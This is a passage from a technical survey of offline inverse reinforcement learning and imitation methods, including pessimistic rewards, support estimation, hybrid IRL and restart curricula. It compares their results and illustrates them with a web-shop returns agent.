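They also tried thresholds of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in each of 12 cases and reported the one with the highest true score. 0.6 scored highest in 9 of them, so more caution was not always better. But on Walker2d with random data, moving from 0.6 to the less cautious 0.8 cut the score from 2,989.8 to 1,083.2. The shop has no automatic measure of success, so it would have to judge test returns by hand to tune this setting.

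CLARE is also conservative in ways that don't involve the reward. Its imagined rollouts start from recorded states and last only five steps, and a separate penalty keeps the learner's actions close to recorded ones.

### What a low estimate guarantees

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, give a method whose low estimates come with a proof. They call it Reward Learning with Pessimism. It applies to tasks with a finite number of states and builds on a classical formula for rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal:

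$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-A(s,a)\cdot\mathbf{1}[a\text{ is not an expert action}].$$

We can choose any value V for each page and any penalty A ≥ 0 for each action the expert wouldn't take. Suppose the order list has value 5, the return form 4 and the "Contact seller" page 2, and the penalty for contacting the seller is 1.5. Clicking "Return item" gives a reward of 5 − 4 = 1 and leads to a page with value 4, for a total of 5. Clicking "Contact seller" gives a reward of 5 − 2 − 1.5 = 1.5 and leads to a page with value 2, for a total of 3.5. The employee's choice, "Return item", has the higher total even though its immediate reward is lower.

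The formula requires knowing where each action leads. The algorithm estimates this from the data and then subtracts a penalty, which is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the action appears. For an action that never appears, the penalty reaches its cap, a constant times the number of steps in the task. The penalty for one unrecorded click can therefore be about as large as the total reward for a successful attempt.

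Zhao and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the resulting reward is with high probability no higher than the true one at any state and action. "True" here means the reward that the formula would give for the same V and A if the site's behaviour were fully known, not the reward the employee had in mind, which the recordings can't identify.

A low estimate is safe if it is also accurate along one good route. Let π̂ be the best policy under the estimate r̂, and suppose the estimate is off by at most ε on the expert's route. If J is the total reward of a policy, then

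$$J(\hat\pi;r)\;\ge\;J(\hat\pi;\hat r)\;\ge\;J(\pi_E;\hat r)\;\ge\;J(\pi_E;r)-\varepsilon.$$

From left to right, the inequalities hold because r̂ never exceeds r, because π̂ is the best policy under r̂, and because r̂ is accurate on the expert's route. Errors elsewhere don't matter as long as they are all underestimates.

In the ensemble example, the loop is really worth 0, so μ − kσ is a lower bound on its value only if k is at least 1.78. At k = 1.78, the expert route scores 0.82, the loop 0 and the shortcut −0.12, so the learner takes the expert route. If the shortcut is really worth 1.1 and the expert route 1.0, this cautious choice earns 0.1 less than the shortcut would have.

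The proof requires far more data than a few demonstrations. For complete expert recordings, the number required grows roughly as H³S/ε², where H is the number of steps, S is the number of states and ε is the allowed error. For a shop with 20 pages, seven-step returns and an allowed error of 0.5, that would be about 27,000 recordings for a single choice of V and A, leaving out constants and logarithms. If the state is the whole history, S is enormous.

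### Which rewards fit the recordings?

Another approach is to keep all the reward functions that could explain the expert's behaviour instead of picking one. These make up the feasible reward set, and under each of them no behaviour earns more than the expert's. To find the set, one could imagine listing every possible reward function for the shop and crossing out each one under which some other behaviour would earn more than the employee's.

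Ruling out rewards requires knowing where the actions the expert didn't take would lead, and the demonstrations don't show that. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, therefore define two sets of rewards that partial data can identify. The inner set holds rewards that make the expert optimal wherever the unrecorded actions lead. The outer set holds rewards that make the expert optimal for at least one possible set of outcomes of those actions. The feasible set lies between the two.

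| Candidate reward | Status given only the employee's recordings |
|---|---|
| 0 for each recorded click, −1 for anything else | Feasible for certain, because nothing can earn more than 0 |
| 1 for closing the browser on the first page, 0 otherwise | Infeasible for certain, because closing it beats her total of 0 |
| 1 for reaching the confirmation page, −0.1 per click | Undecided |

She earns 0.3 under the last reward because she needs seven clicks. If some untried button leads to the confirmation page in three clicks, that route earns 0.7, so the reward is infeasible. Otherwise, the reward may be feasible.

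Lazzati and colleagues give two algorithms, IRLO and PIRLO. IRLO computes both sets from estimates of where actions lead, which can be wrong when data are limited. PIRLO replaces these estimates with confidence ranges, which shrinks the inner set and enlarges the outer one. With high probability, every reward in its inner set is feasible and every feasible reward is in its outer set. PIRLO can also check rewards produced by other methods, as Lazzati and colleagues did with highway driving data. They object that Zhao and colleagues' rewards make the expert only nearly optimal, and only if the data come from behaviour close enough to hers. The rewards in PIRLO's inner set make her exactly optimal, though PIRLO needs more data to estimate the sets accurately.

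Lazzati and colleagues also prove a result about expert-only data, which they title "A Bitter Lesson". On any page the expert visits, a reward in the inner set can't give another action a higher immediate reward than hers. The data can't rule out that another button leads to exactly the same page as hers. If that button also had a higher immediate reward, clicking it would be better than her choice. They conclude that inverse reinforcement learning then comes close to cloning and has the same limitations. In the table, the reward a shop manager would probably choose is the undecided one, and more recordings of the same employee would not change that.

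Knowing where the other button leads removes this restriction. If it leads somewhere different from the expert's button, some reward in the inner set gives the other button the higher immediate reward, as with "Contact seller" above. A log of an ordinary customer's visit shows where a link goes just as well as an expert's demonstration does.

The feasible set requires the expert's behaviour to be best from the starting page but puts no condition on what is best on pages she never reaches. This matters for agents because an imperfect learner does reach those pages. Lazzati and colleagues regard them as irrelevant because an optimal policy never reaches them. Pages the expert reaches only rarely can also be missing from the recordings. If one return in 20 runs into an expired session, three recordings have a 14% chance of showing it, and 59 are needed for a 95% chance.

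### Lowering the values instead of the reward

Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, puts the caution into the value function. The method alternates between two steps and needs neither a dynamics model nor a policy during reward learning. First, it fits a Q-function to the current reward, with an added penalty on each recorded page:

$$\alpha\Big[\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}-Q(s,a_{\text{recorded}})\Big].$$

If a page has three buttons, each with a Q-value of 2, a gradient step on the penalty raises the recorded button's value by twice as much as it lowers each of the others. The method then computes the reward from the Q-values as r = Q(s, a) − γ log Σ exp Q(s′, a′), much as InversePRM obtains a reward from differences in Q.

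This penalty acts directly only on recorded pages. It lowers the value of the unfamiliar link on the account page in situation (b), but the refund pages in situation (c) appear in no recording, so their values still come from generalisation. If all the data come from the expert, the expression in brackets is the behavioural cloning loss, with action probabilities proportional to exp Q.

Park tested the method on four simulated robots with one and with ten expert trajectories. These tests are much closer to the few-demonstration case than CLARE's. With one trajectory, the method outperformed cloning and two other imitation methods on three robots, while ValueDice was slightly better on Half-Cheetah. Park reports the results only as learning curves and doesn't compare the method with CLARE. Park also trained a new policy on each learned reward inside the simulator, so the scores include practice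 that a purely offline agent wouldn't get.

There are other reasons to be cautious about this result. Park's main text fits the reward to all recorded transitions, but the pseudocode uses only the expert's. If the pseudocode is right, the reward network is never trained on a mistake. The convergence theory also assumes that the demonstrations determine the reward uniquely, which one trajectory is very unlikely to do. Yue and colleagues had also tried a conservative value method inside ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and it scored 23.2 on Walker2d with 10,000 expert steps. The difference may be because their version used a dynamics model and Park's doesn't, but neither paper tests this.

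### What would carry over to web agents?

CLARE needs a dynamics model, which for a website means a model that predicts the next page. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one in *DynaWeb* by fine-tuning a 120-billion-parameter language model on recorded web sessions. Given a page and an action, it describes what will change and then writes out the new page. They trained an 8-billion-parameter agent on a mix of sessions generated with this model and real expert sessions. The agent completed 31.0% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark that uses simulated websites. Before this training it completed 15.8%, and the best baseline, which had practised on real sites, completed 26.7%. When they skipped fine-tuning the large model, the trained agent completed only 20.9%.

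Imagined pages can be good enough to train on, but agents trained only on imagined sessions did worse than agents trained by plain supervised fine-tuning. Results were best with imagined sessions of four to five steps, about the length that CLARE uses.

The size of the prediction errors shows why. About 64% of actions changed only part of a page, and for these the predicted change matched the real one 97% of the time. The other 36% led to a new page, and about 12% of those predictions were completely wrong. Together, these rates give roughly a 6% chance of a bad prediction at each step, or a 36% chance of at least one over a seven-step return if the errors are independent. With a discount of 0.9, which suits a task of about ten steps, a 6% error contributes 1.1 to CLARE's bound, whose largest meaningful value is 2. With a discount of 0.99, it contributes 12.

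CLARE also needs a measure of how uncertain each prediction is. Its robot models output a variance with every prediction, but Ding and colleagues' model generates a page without one. Sampling several predictions and comparing them could give an estimate, but a model that invents the same non-existent refund button every time would look certain. Their agent also got its reward from a language model's judgement of whether the imagined session had completed the task, so the experiment doesn't test a reward learned from demonstrations.

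Ensembles of reward models have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues designed CROP to avoid uncertainty estimates partly because the assumptions behind those estimates may fail for neural networks. With language models, people would usually fine-tune every member from the same base model, so the members may also share its mistakes. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.9, the spread between members is only about a third of the real uncertainty (√0.1 ≈ 0.32).

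A larger k would make up for this if every route were affected equally, but the members may share a mistake on one kind of page. Suppose the base model tends to rate comparing refund options as sensible, so all members give the loop a high score and its spread drops from 0.9 to 0.2. Then k has to exceed 6 before the expert route scores higher than the loop. Choudhury's ensemble, whose scores all rose while success fell, is at least consistent with this explanation. Building the ensemble from different base models might help, but they may have been trained on much the same text.

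### Caution and solutions better than the expert's

The main objection to pessimism is that it penalises anything the expert didn't do, including solutions better than hers. In the ensemble example, it rules out the shortcut as well as the loop. Li and colleagues note that as CROP's caution level grows without limit, the best policy picks the most common recorded action. Learning a reward might then produce little more than a clone of the recorded behaviour.

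Two replies seem reasonable to me in substance, though neither removes the objection entirely. The losses are lopsided.

A learner that rejects a good shortcut loses only the difference in return between the shortcut and the expert route, 0.1 in the earlier example, while one that accepts the loop loses the whole return. This caution is a good choice if the shop would be happy with an agent that matches its employee, but a poor one if the employee is slow or makes mistakes.

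The penalty also depends on uncertainty, which more data can reduce. Suppose a customer log shows that the link on the account page opens the ordinary return form, so most of the shortcut consists of pages the employee used. The shortcut's spread might then fall to 0.3, the level at which it is acceptable under a cautious reward. This works only if the reward treats the form as the same page however the learner reached it. Even a complete map of the site doesn't show whether the employee had a reason to avoid the link.

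Pessimism can also penalize recovery, arguably a more serious problem for an agent that makes mistakes. Suppose a return earns 1.0 over seven steps, about 0.14 per step, and the session expires after the first. Signing in again takes two unfamiliar steps, and the remaining six earn about 0.86. If pessimism lowers the reward for each unfamiliar step to −0.5, recovering earns −0.14 in total, so the learner does better by giving up.

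## Can similarity to expert data serve as the reward?

In the last example, pessimism pushed the unfamiliar sign-in steps below zero and so made giving up the better choice. Support estimation treats thin data more gently. It gives a step a reward near 1 if the step resembles the expert's recorded ones, and near 0 if it doesn't. Under such a reward, the two sign-in steps earn almost nothing and the six familiar steps after them earn about 0.9 each. Recovering then earns about 5.4 in total, and giving up earns nothing. (This holds only if the score depends on the current page and ignores the detour that led to it.)

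The reward depends only on the demonstrations, so it does not need retraining as the learner changes. *Random Expert Distillation* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019) motivates it with an ideal case in which the expert always takes the same action in a given state, there are finitely many actions, and the reward is exactly 1 on the expert's support (the state-action pairs the expert visits) and 0 elsewhere. An agent that maximises this reward imitates the expert exactly. If the expert's behaviour varies so much that the support includes every state-action pair, the reward is 1 everywhere and gives the agent no information. In practice, the support is hard to estimate from a few demonstrations.

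### Predicting a random network

Random Expert Distillation, or RED, estimates support in four steps:

1. Set up a target network with random weights and leave it untrained. It turns each state-action pair into a list of numbers that mean nothing but never change.
2. Train a second network, the predictor, to output the same numbers for the expert's pairs.
3. For any new pair, measure the squared error L between the two outputs. It is small near the expert's data and usually larger elsewhere, where the predictor had no training.
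4. Turn the error into a reward, r = exp(−σL).

With σ = 5, an error of 0.02 gives a reward of 0.90 and an error of 0.9 gives 0.011. The predictor can match the target by luck on an unfamiliar pair, so the networks have many outputs to make a complete match less likely.

A discriminator may give an unfamiliar page any score, whereas RED will usually give it a low one. But a crashed page and the valid shortcut in situation (b) can both score 0.011, because the error measures only unfamiliarity and they may be equally unfamiliar.

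Wang and colleagues choose σ so that the expert's own steps mostly score close to 1. This can go wrong with three recordings, because the predictor was trained on those same steps. If its error on them is 0.001, they score 0.95 even with σ = 50. A fourth return by the same employee, with an error of 0.02, would then score only 0.37. Choosing σ on a recording that the predictor hasn't seen would avoid this.

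RED is closely related to the ensembles used for pessimism. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that for infinitely wide networks, the expected prediction error equals the variance of an ensemble, apart from a constant factor. The match is only approximate for real, finite networks, but it suggests that RED keeps the ensemble's spread and discards its mean. In the earlier shop example, the loop and the shortcut had spreads of 0.9 and 0.8, so a reward based on spread would barely separate them.

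*From Novelty to Imitation* (Chaudhary and Behera, 2025) applies the method to pairs of consecutive states, without actions, to add rewards to an existing dataset. It also presents a theorem that the average error is higher on mixed data than on expert data. The theorem assumes that some region outside the expert's support has a higher error, which is most of what it should prove, and the conclusion still doesn't follow. If the expert's steps have an average error of 0.6, and steps outside the expert's support have errors of 1 and 0 in equal numbers, the assumptions hold, but the average outside is only 0.5, so mixed data has a lower average error than expert data. This counterexample is artificial, because a well-trained predictor should have an error far below 0.6 on expert data. Even so, a theorem about averages couldn't guarantee a low reward for any particular unfamiliar page.

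### Where unfamiliar means dangerous

Wang and colleagues tested RED on five simulated robots, using four complete expert trajectories for each. RED matched GAIL on the one-legged hopper (3,626 against 3,614) and beat it on the ant and a reaching arm, but did clearly worse on the two-legged runner. On the runner and the ant, RED had to start from a cloned policy, while GAIL could start from random behaviour. Wang and colleagues suspect that GAIL's changing reward encourages more exploration.

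Wang and colleagues' driving test used a single human demonstration. The car had to follow a straight track and avoid randomly placed obstacles, and a perfect run scored 7,485. RED averaged 4,825 over five runs, compared with 1,033 for cloning and 795 for GAIL, which often lost the ability to avoid an obstacle after its discriminator was updated. RED gave collisions and near-collisions almost no reward. It also penalized ending an attempt in an unfamiliar state. The paper mentions this penalty only for RED and a close variant, so it may explain part of the gap.

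On that track, unfamiliarity is a good sign of danger because the driver had little reason to avoid anything except crashes. But on the shop's site, the pages the employee never opened include a pointless loop, a useful shortcut and a sign-in form.

Familiar steps can be useless too. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020) gives an example with four states in a row and a goal at one end. The expert moves towards the goal, but one time in ten she moves back from the third state to the second. Both moves appear in the recordings, so RED scores them alike, and a learner that always moves back from the third state can cycle forever without losing any reward. In the shop, suppose the employee once opened the wrong order and clicked "Back". At 0.9 per familiar step, an agent that goes back and forth between the order list and an order for 40 steps earns 36,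 while one that completes the return in seven steps earns 6.3.

### Weighting the discriminator by familiarity

Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020), in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, combine the two kinds of reward. If S is RED's score and D is the discriminator's output, the method, SAIL, uses

$$r(s,a)=S(s,a)\,D(s,a).$$

The discriminator still trains against the learner, so it can lower the reward for steps that the learner repeats too often. S limits the reward where expert data are sparse. For example, an unfamiliar refund page with D = 0.95 and S = 0.011 gets a reward of 0.95 × 0.011 ≈ 0.01. Adding the scores would give 0.96, and in preliminary experiments addition did noticeably worse than multiplication.

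The experiments used sparse expert data, keeping only every twentieth step. Four trajectories supplied 200 state-action pairs for each robot except the humanoid, which had 80 trajectories. The table shows the best of five training runs for each method. "Bounded GAIL" uses D as the reward instead of −log(1−D).

| Robot | RED | GAIL | Bounded GAIL | SAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,057 | 3,827 | 3,811 | 3,812 | 3,778 |
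| Half-Cheetah | 0 | 4,605 | 4,510 | 4,632 | 4,160 |
| Walker2d | 2,373 | 5,295 | 5,388 | 5,439 | 5,506 |
| Ant | 1,006 | 1,013 | 3,413 | 4,176 | 4,821 |
| Humanoid | 6,012 | 8,781 | 10,133 | 10,590 | 10,413 |

RED alone did poorly on thinned-out trajectories. On the hopper, it had scored 3,626 with four complete trajectories, and it lost most of that reward when they were thinned out. SAIL did well even where RED failed, but support estimation explains only part of its success. On the ant, bounding the reward added 2,400 points to GAIL's score, and weighting the reward by the support estimate S added another 763.

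SAIL's clearest benefit was consistency. Over 50 test runs, the humanoid's score had a standard deviation of 52 with SAIL, 1,859 with bounded GAIL and 3,112 with GAIL, because the GAIL policies occasionally fell over. These figures come from the best of five training runs, so they don't show how often training fails. But GAIL was also less consistent in the training curves, where it settled on a poor policy in two of its five humanoid runs.

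SAIL also reduces the bias towards long attempts that a non-negative reward creates. Here are the three behaviours from the earlier example, with the same values of D.

| Behaviour | Steps | D | Total with D alone | S | Total with S·D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the return | 7 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 3.15 |
| Circles the refund pages | 40 | 0.3 | 12 | 0.011 | 0.13 |
| Gives up at once | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.001 |

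Completing the return now scores much higher than circling, as long as the refund pages look unfamiliar. Circling scores higher again once the refund pages' S exceeds 0.26, which with σ = 5 means an error below 0.27. This is quite possible, because pages on the same site share menus and wording.

Wang and colleagues tested this bias in a lunar-landing game with ten human demonstrations. When only a successful landing ended an attempt, GAIL scored −7. The absorbing-state fix raised the score to 110, and support weighting (SAIL) raised it to 261, close to the expert's 254. When only the time limit ended an attempt, GAIL sometimes hovered at the goal to collect reward. SAIL still recovered the expert's behaviour, but it swung between hovering and landing during training, and Wang and colleagues conclude that SAIL only partly solves the problem.

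### Modelling the learner's own steps

RED gives little guidance to a learner that starts far from the expert. With σ = 5, errors of 0.9 and 2 give rewards of 0.011 and 0.00005, so moving from the second to the first brings almost no improvement. Li, Huang and Su (2025), in *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning*, add a second predictor, which trains on the learner's steps. Their method is CDRED. In the version they used for all experiments, the reward is

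$$R=-\sigma\,(0.8\,b_E-0.2\,b_\pi),$$

where b_E measures how unfamiliar a step is relative to the expert's data and b_π how unfamiliar it is relative to the learner's own. Each is mostly a squared prediction error, plus a small correction for how often the step has occurred. With σ = 1, the reward works out as follows.

| Step | b_E | b_π | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike the expert's, and the learner takes it often | 0.9 | 0.02 | −0.72 |
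| Unlike the expert's, and new to the learner | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.54 |
| Like the expert's, and new to the learner | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| Like the expert's, and the learner takes it often | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

When the learner is far from the expert data, it earns more reward for trying something new than for repeating itself, and still more for taking an expert-like step. The expert term also keeps falling with distance from the expert data instead of levelling off near zero. However, most of these rewards are negative, so CDRED might encourage the learner to end an attempt early on tasks that allow it.

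On six robot-arm tasks with 100 expert trajectories each, Li and colleagues report that CDRED's success rates ranged from 81% to 99%. The best competing method's rates ranged from 34% to 90%. In a separate test, CDRED needed only five trajectories to match the expert at picking an object from a bin and making a simulated cheetah run. It also came close to the expert on a humanoid walking task that SAIL failed to learn. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because CDRED also learns a model of the environment and uses it to plan.

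CDRED measures familiarity on this model's internal features, which are trained to predict what happens next. When Li and colleagues measured familiarity on raw observations instead, the method failed completely on high-dimensional tasks.

### Disagreement among clones

Brantley and colleagues estimate support from the disagreement among five clones rather than from a random target. Each clone is trained on a resampled copy of the demonstrations. As with an ensemble of reward networks, widely spread predictions indicate thin data. If the clones give "Return item" probabilities between 0.94 and 0.98, the variance is about 0.0002. If their probabilities for "Details" on the refund comparison page are 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.6, the variance is 0.092. The reward is +1 when the variance is no higher than the 98th percentile of the variances on the expert's own steps, and −1 otherwise. With 21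 recorded steps, this percentile is close to the largest value, so a single odd step can set the threshold.

As *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) points out, RED scores the state and action together, while the clones model only the action given the state. If an error page has a single "OK" button, all five clones will click it, so clicking it earns +1 however unfamiliar the page is. The clones may also disagree on a familiar page if it offers two equally good buttons.

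The learner alternates between reinforcement learning on this reward and ordinary cloning. With three expert trajectories per game, both parts mattered.

| Game | Both | Disagreement reward only | Cloning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Space Invaders* | 556 | 102 | 257 |
| *Breakout* | 287 | 78 | 3 |
| *Beam Rider* | 2,033 | 538 | 690 |

The similarity reward alone did worse than plain cloning on two of the three games. It draws the learner back towards familiar states, and the cloning updates teach it what to do there.

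The combination can be fragile. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents learned to steer a car around a track from camera-like images. With one demonstration, the best checkpoint scored 61% or 112% higher than the best clone, depending on which expert supplied the data, but it still reached only about 350 points, while the experts scored around 900. Petrazzini and Antonelo also picked those checkpoints by the true score, which the shop wouldn't have. By the end of training, the gains had mostly vanished. In one run with 20 demonstrations, the score fell from 802 to 218.

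For one type of policy, the reward often stayed at +1 even when the car was driving badly or had left the track, so it gave the learner little information about how to improve. Larger ensembles and changes to the reward did not prevent the decline. Each setting had only one main training run, but the pattern appeared in every setting.

### What counts as similar in text?

Comparing a web agent's pages with an expert's requires a choice of features, usually an embedding. Suppose the expert's final page reads "Your return has been submitted". A simple embedding that counts words gives "Your return has not been submitted" a cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical counts. "We've received your return" gets only 0.45, although it also indicates success. Modern embeddings capture meaning much better, but a page's menus, layout and standard phrases can still outweigh the one word that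 shows whether the task succeeded. If the comparison includes the agent's own writing, similarity can also depend on who wrote a step, since a step may look unfamiliar merely because its reasoning is longer than the expert's.

Li and colleagues' results suggest comparing pages by features that predict what the site will do next. Training would encourage these features to differ between a submitted return and a failed one, because different pages follow. Learning them takes many recorded or practice sessions, though these needn't come from an expert.

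*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a language model for similarity more directly. It compares the model's action at each step with the one a stronger model took, using the score 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of both texts. The comparison excludes the model's private reasoning, which removes one source of shortcuts. But on this score, "return(order=4831)" is a 94% match for "return(order=4821)" although it returns the wrong order, and "yes" is a 0% match for "confirm". The method also needs an expert action for each step it scores, so it can't measure how familiar a page is when the learner has reached it without an expert action to compare against.

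Brantley and colleagues suggested in 2020 that their disagreement reward could be used to fine-tune language models, whose text can drift away from their training data. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of RED, SAIL, CDRED or clone disagreement on a language-model agent that uses websites or writes code.

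## How can training keep the agent near states the experts reached?

A wrong score for the refund comparison page does no harm if the learner never opens that page. Training can therefore limit how often the learner reaches pages where the reward is unreliable, instead of correcting the reward. This can also greatly reduce the practice the learner needs, since most of what it could try is nothing like what the expert does.

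### A tree with a million leaves

*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a binary tree. The learner starts at the top and goes left or right at each step until it reaches a leaf. The expert always goes left, and only the leftmost leaf has any true reward. The learned reward is 1 at that leaf, but it is also mistakenly 1 at another leaf.

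A tree of depth 20 has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves. A learner that picks directions at random needs about 524,000 attempts on average to reach one of the two rewarded leaves. If it finds the spurious one first, the next reward update can lower that leaf's score and raise another's, and the learner has to search again.

A more conservative reward doesn't help here. If a correction removes the spurious bonus, so that only the expert's leaf has a reward, random search takes about a million attempts, twice as many as before. The reward is now correct everywhere, but the learner still has to explore to find out where going right leads.

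Wu and colleagues conclude that pessimism should be applied to the Q-function, which estimates the total reward that follows an action. No demonstration goes right, so a pessimistic Q-function gives going right the lowest possible value, which they put at −1/(1−γ), or −100 with a discount of 0.99. Going left at the top has a value of 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.83, because in the demonstrations it leads to a reward of 1 nineteen steps later. The learner therefore goes left every time and reaches the expert's leaf on its first attempt.

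### Pessimistic values, with practice

Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset, already has algorithms that produce such values. In the version that Wu and colleagues use for their analysis, the Q-function minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))-Q(s,a)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(\text{Bellman error})^2\big].$$

The first term lowers the value of the learner's preferred action π(s) relative to the recorded action a. The second pushes Q for each recorded step toward that step's reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The learner then looks for actions with higher values than the recorded ones, even under this unfavourable estimate.

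Their method, HyIRL (hybrid inverse reinforcement learning), runs such an algorithm inside the usual alternation between reward and policy:

1. Put the expert's steps in a data pool.
2. Train a policy on the pool by offline reinforcement learning, with the current reward.
3. Update the reward to separate the expert's steps from those of all the policies so far.
4. Let the new policy practise, add its steps to the pool, and return to step 2.

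A purely offline learner would skip step 4 and never see the results of its own mistakes. In HyIRL, once the learner visits a page, that page is in the data. Its reward is usually low, but the learner can find out which click leads back to familiar pages.

Pessimistic values, like a conservative reward, discourage the first click towards the loop in (c) or the shortcut in (b). The expired session in (a) is different because the site sends the learner there whatever it does. The recordings include none of the buttons on that page, so they don't favour any of them, and the learner has to try some before it can learn to recover.

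### How much practice it saves

Step 1 of HyIRL, called expert replay, is useful even without pessimism. Wu and colleagues tested it on four simulated robots with 16 demonstrations each. With the expert's steps in the pool, the learner reached 90% of the expert's performance on the first, third and fourth robots in 140, 207 and 165 iterations. Without them, it still hadn't reached that level after 200, 438 and 284. On the second robot, it took 299 iterations with the expert's steps and 331 without, only about 10% fewer.

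Each iteration used 5,000 practice steps, so even the fastest run needed 700,000. At one step per second in a single browser, that would take eight days.

They then compared expert replay with HyIRL, using four pessimistic algorithms. The table shows how many iterations each needed before it held 90% of the expert's performance for five iterations in a row.

| Robot | Expert replay, no pessimism | Fastest HyIRL version | Slowest HyIRL version |
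|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 148 | 25 | 141 |
| Half-Cheetah | 92 | 12 | 180 |
| Walker2d | 597 | 6 | 107 |
| Ant | 113 | 16 | 52 |

HyIRL was faster in 14 of the 16 combinations. The exceptions were two of the algorithms on Half-Cheetah, and no single algorithm was fastest on every robot. These runs used about 64 demonstrations, or 64,000 expert steps, so they show that pessimism reduces the practice needed when expert data are fairly plentiful, but they didn't test its effect with only three recordings.

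HyIRL's advantage was largest where exploration is hard. In a maze, it reached 97% of the expert's performance, compared with 74% for behavioral cloning and 21% for expert replay without pessimism.

Another test replaced 1% of the learner's actions on Half-Cheetah with random ones. HyIRL reached 107% of the expert's score, expert replay 100% and cloning 78%. Since expert replay did almost as well as HyIRL, the ability to recover probably came from practice, and pessimism at least didn't prevent it.

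### Starting where the expert has been

Training can also place the learner in a state from a demonstration and let it continue from there. In the tree, this cuts the search to about 40 attempts. The learner first starts one step above the expert's leaf and tries both directions. Once it has learned to go left there, it starts one step higher and does the same, and so on for 20 levels. Going right might occasionally lead to the spurious leaf, but that leaf gives no more reward than the expert's.

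On the household text game ALFWorld, Choudhury tried something similar with AgentPRM, the method that learns from whether each rollout succeeded. The agent normally trains on states from its own rollouts, but in this test half of the training states came from the expert's games. The reward model and the starting policy stayed the same. The agent learned faster, and its peak success rate rose from 73.9% to 82%.

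If both figures come from the 134 test games, the gain is 11 games, or about 1.6 standard errors. Choudhury also got a gain without expert states, by adding a few lines to the agent's prompt during training that asked it to think up and explore possible strategies. Success then peaked at 84%.

In the training step, the agent sees a recorded history and proposes alternative actions, which the reward model ranks, so the experiment didn't require restoring a game partway through. The drawback is that this doesn't show what the alternatives would have led to. The reward model had also been fitted to the agent's own rollouts, so its scores on the expert's states were partly extrapolation.

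### When can a task restart in the middle?

To see the consequences of an action, the learner needs a working environment in the same state as the recording. How hard this is depends on where the state is stored:

- **Code in a sandbox.** A copy of the files is often enough. If the task involves a running program or a database, the copy must include those too, and it can't restore anything that happened on an outside service.
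- **A test copy of a website.** The operator can restore the database, the login and the open page. Half-filled forms may exist only in the browser's memory, so they need separate treatment.
- **A live website.** Restoring is usually impossible, because nobody can rewind other customers' orders or a refund that has gone out.

If only the starting state is available, a program can replay the expert's clicks up to the desired page. A seven-step return requires replaying at most six clicks. If the site issues new order numbers or one-time links, the replay fails unless the program adapts the clicks.

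A language model's state also includes its history, so the restart has to put the expert's recorded pages and actions into its context. An agent that only continues from competent work gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes, which is a good reason to draw only half of the starting states from the expert.

### From the end back to the beginning, and then outwards

Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, use restarts as a curriculum for language-model agents. The agent first starts a step or two from the end of a successful trajectory. Once it succeeds reliably from there, they move the start back a fixed number of steps. This reverse stage ends when the agent can solve most training tasks from the beginning.

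In the forward stage that follows, the agent always starts at the beginning and explores. Its first few actions may take it to states outside every reference trajectory, and training continues from those states too.

The method also divides the credit for an attempt between its first part and the rest. In an example from the shop, the agent makes eight short attempts from the order list. Six reach the return form and two reach a help page. The agent then continues twice from each page. One continuation from the form succeeds, and both from the help page fail.

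| Page reached | Attempts | Success from there | Credit for getting there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return form | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.375 = +0.125 |
| Help page | 2 | 0 | 0 − 0.375 = −0.375 |

The average success rate over the eight attempts is 0.375. Clicks that lead to the form now earn credit even when the agent later makes a mistake there. For the second part, training compares the two continuations from the same page, so the successful one gets +1 and the failed one gets −1.

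Du and colleagues tested this method on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits an instruction. A model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 90.1% of ALFWorld tasks and 80.2% of WebShop tasks when trained this way, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% under GRPO, a standard method that compares whole attempts at the same task. With 7 billion parameters, the new method reached 96.1% and 82.6%.

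GRPO didn't have the reference trajectories, so part of the gap may come from that extra information. Comparing versions of the method with each other is more informative. With the smaller model on WebShop, the reverse stage alone gave 68.8%, adding the forward stage gave 74.7%, and dividing the credit in both stages gave 80.2%.

The curriculum requires a successful trajectory for every training task and an environment that can restart partway through a task. The result supports restarts as a way to train agents, but it doesn't test whether they protect an agent from a faulty learned reward, because the curriculum uses true success as the reward. The shop has three recorded returns, so it could run the reverse stage on only three tasks.

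### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

When restarts aren't possible, a penalty can discourage the learner from moving away from a reference policy, such as a clone of the expert. The usual objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the learner's action probabilities differ from the reference's. For a single choice, the best policy has a simple form:

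$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

An action that the reference never takes keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. Otherwise, a small β lets the reward dominate.

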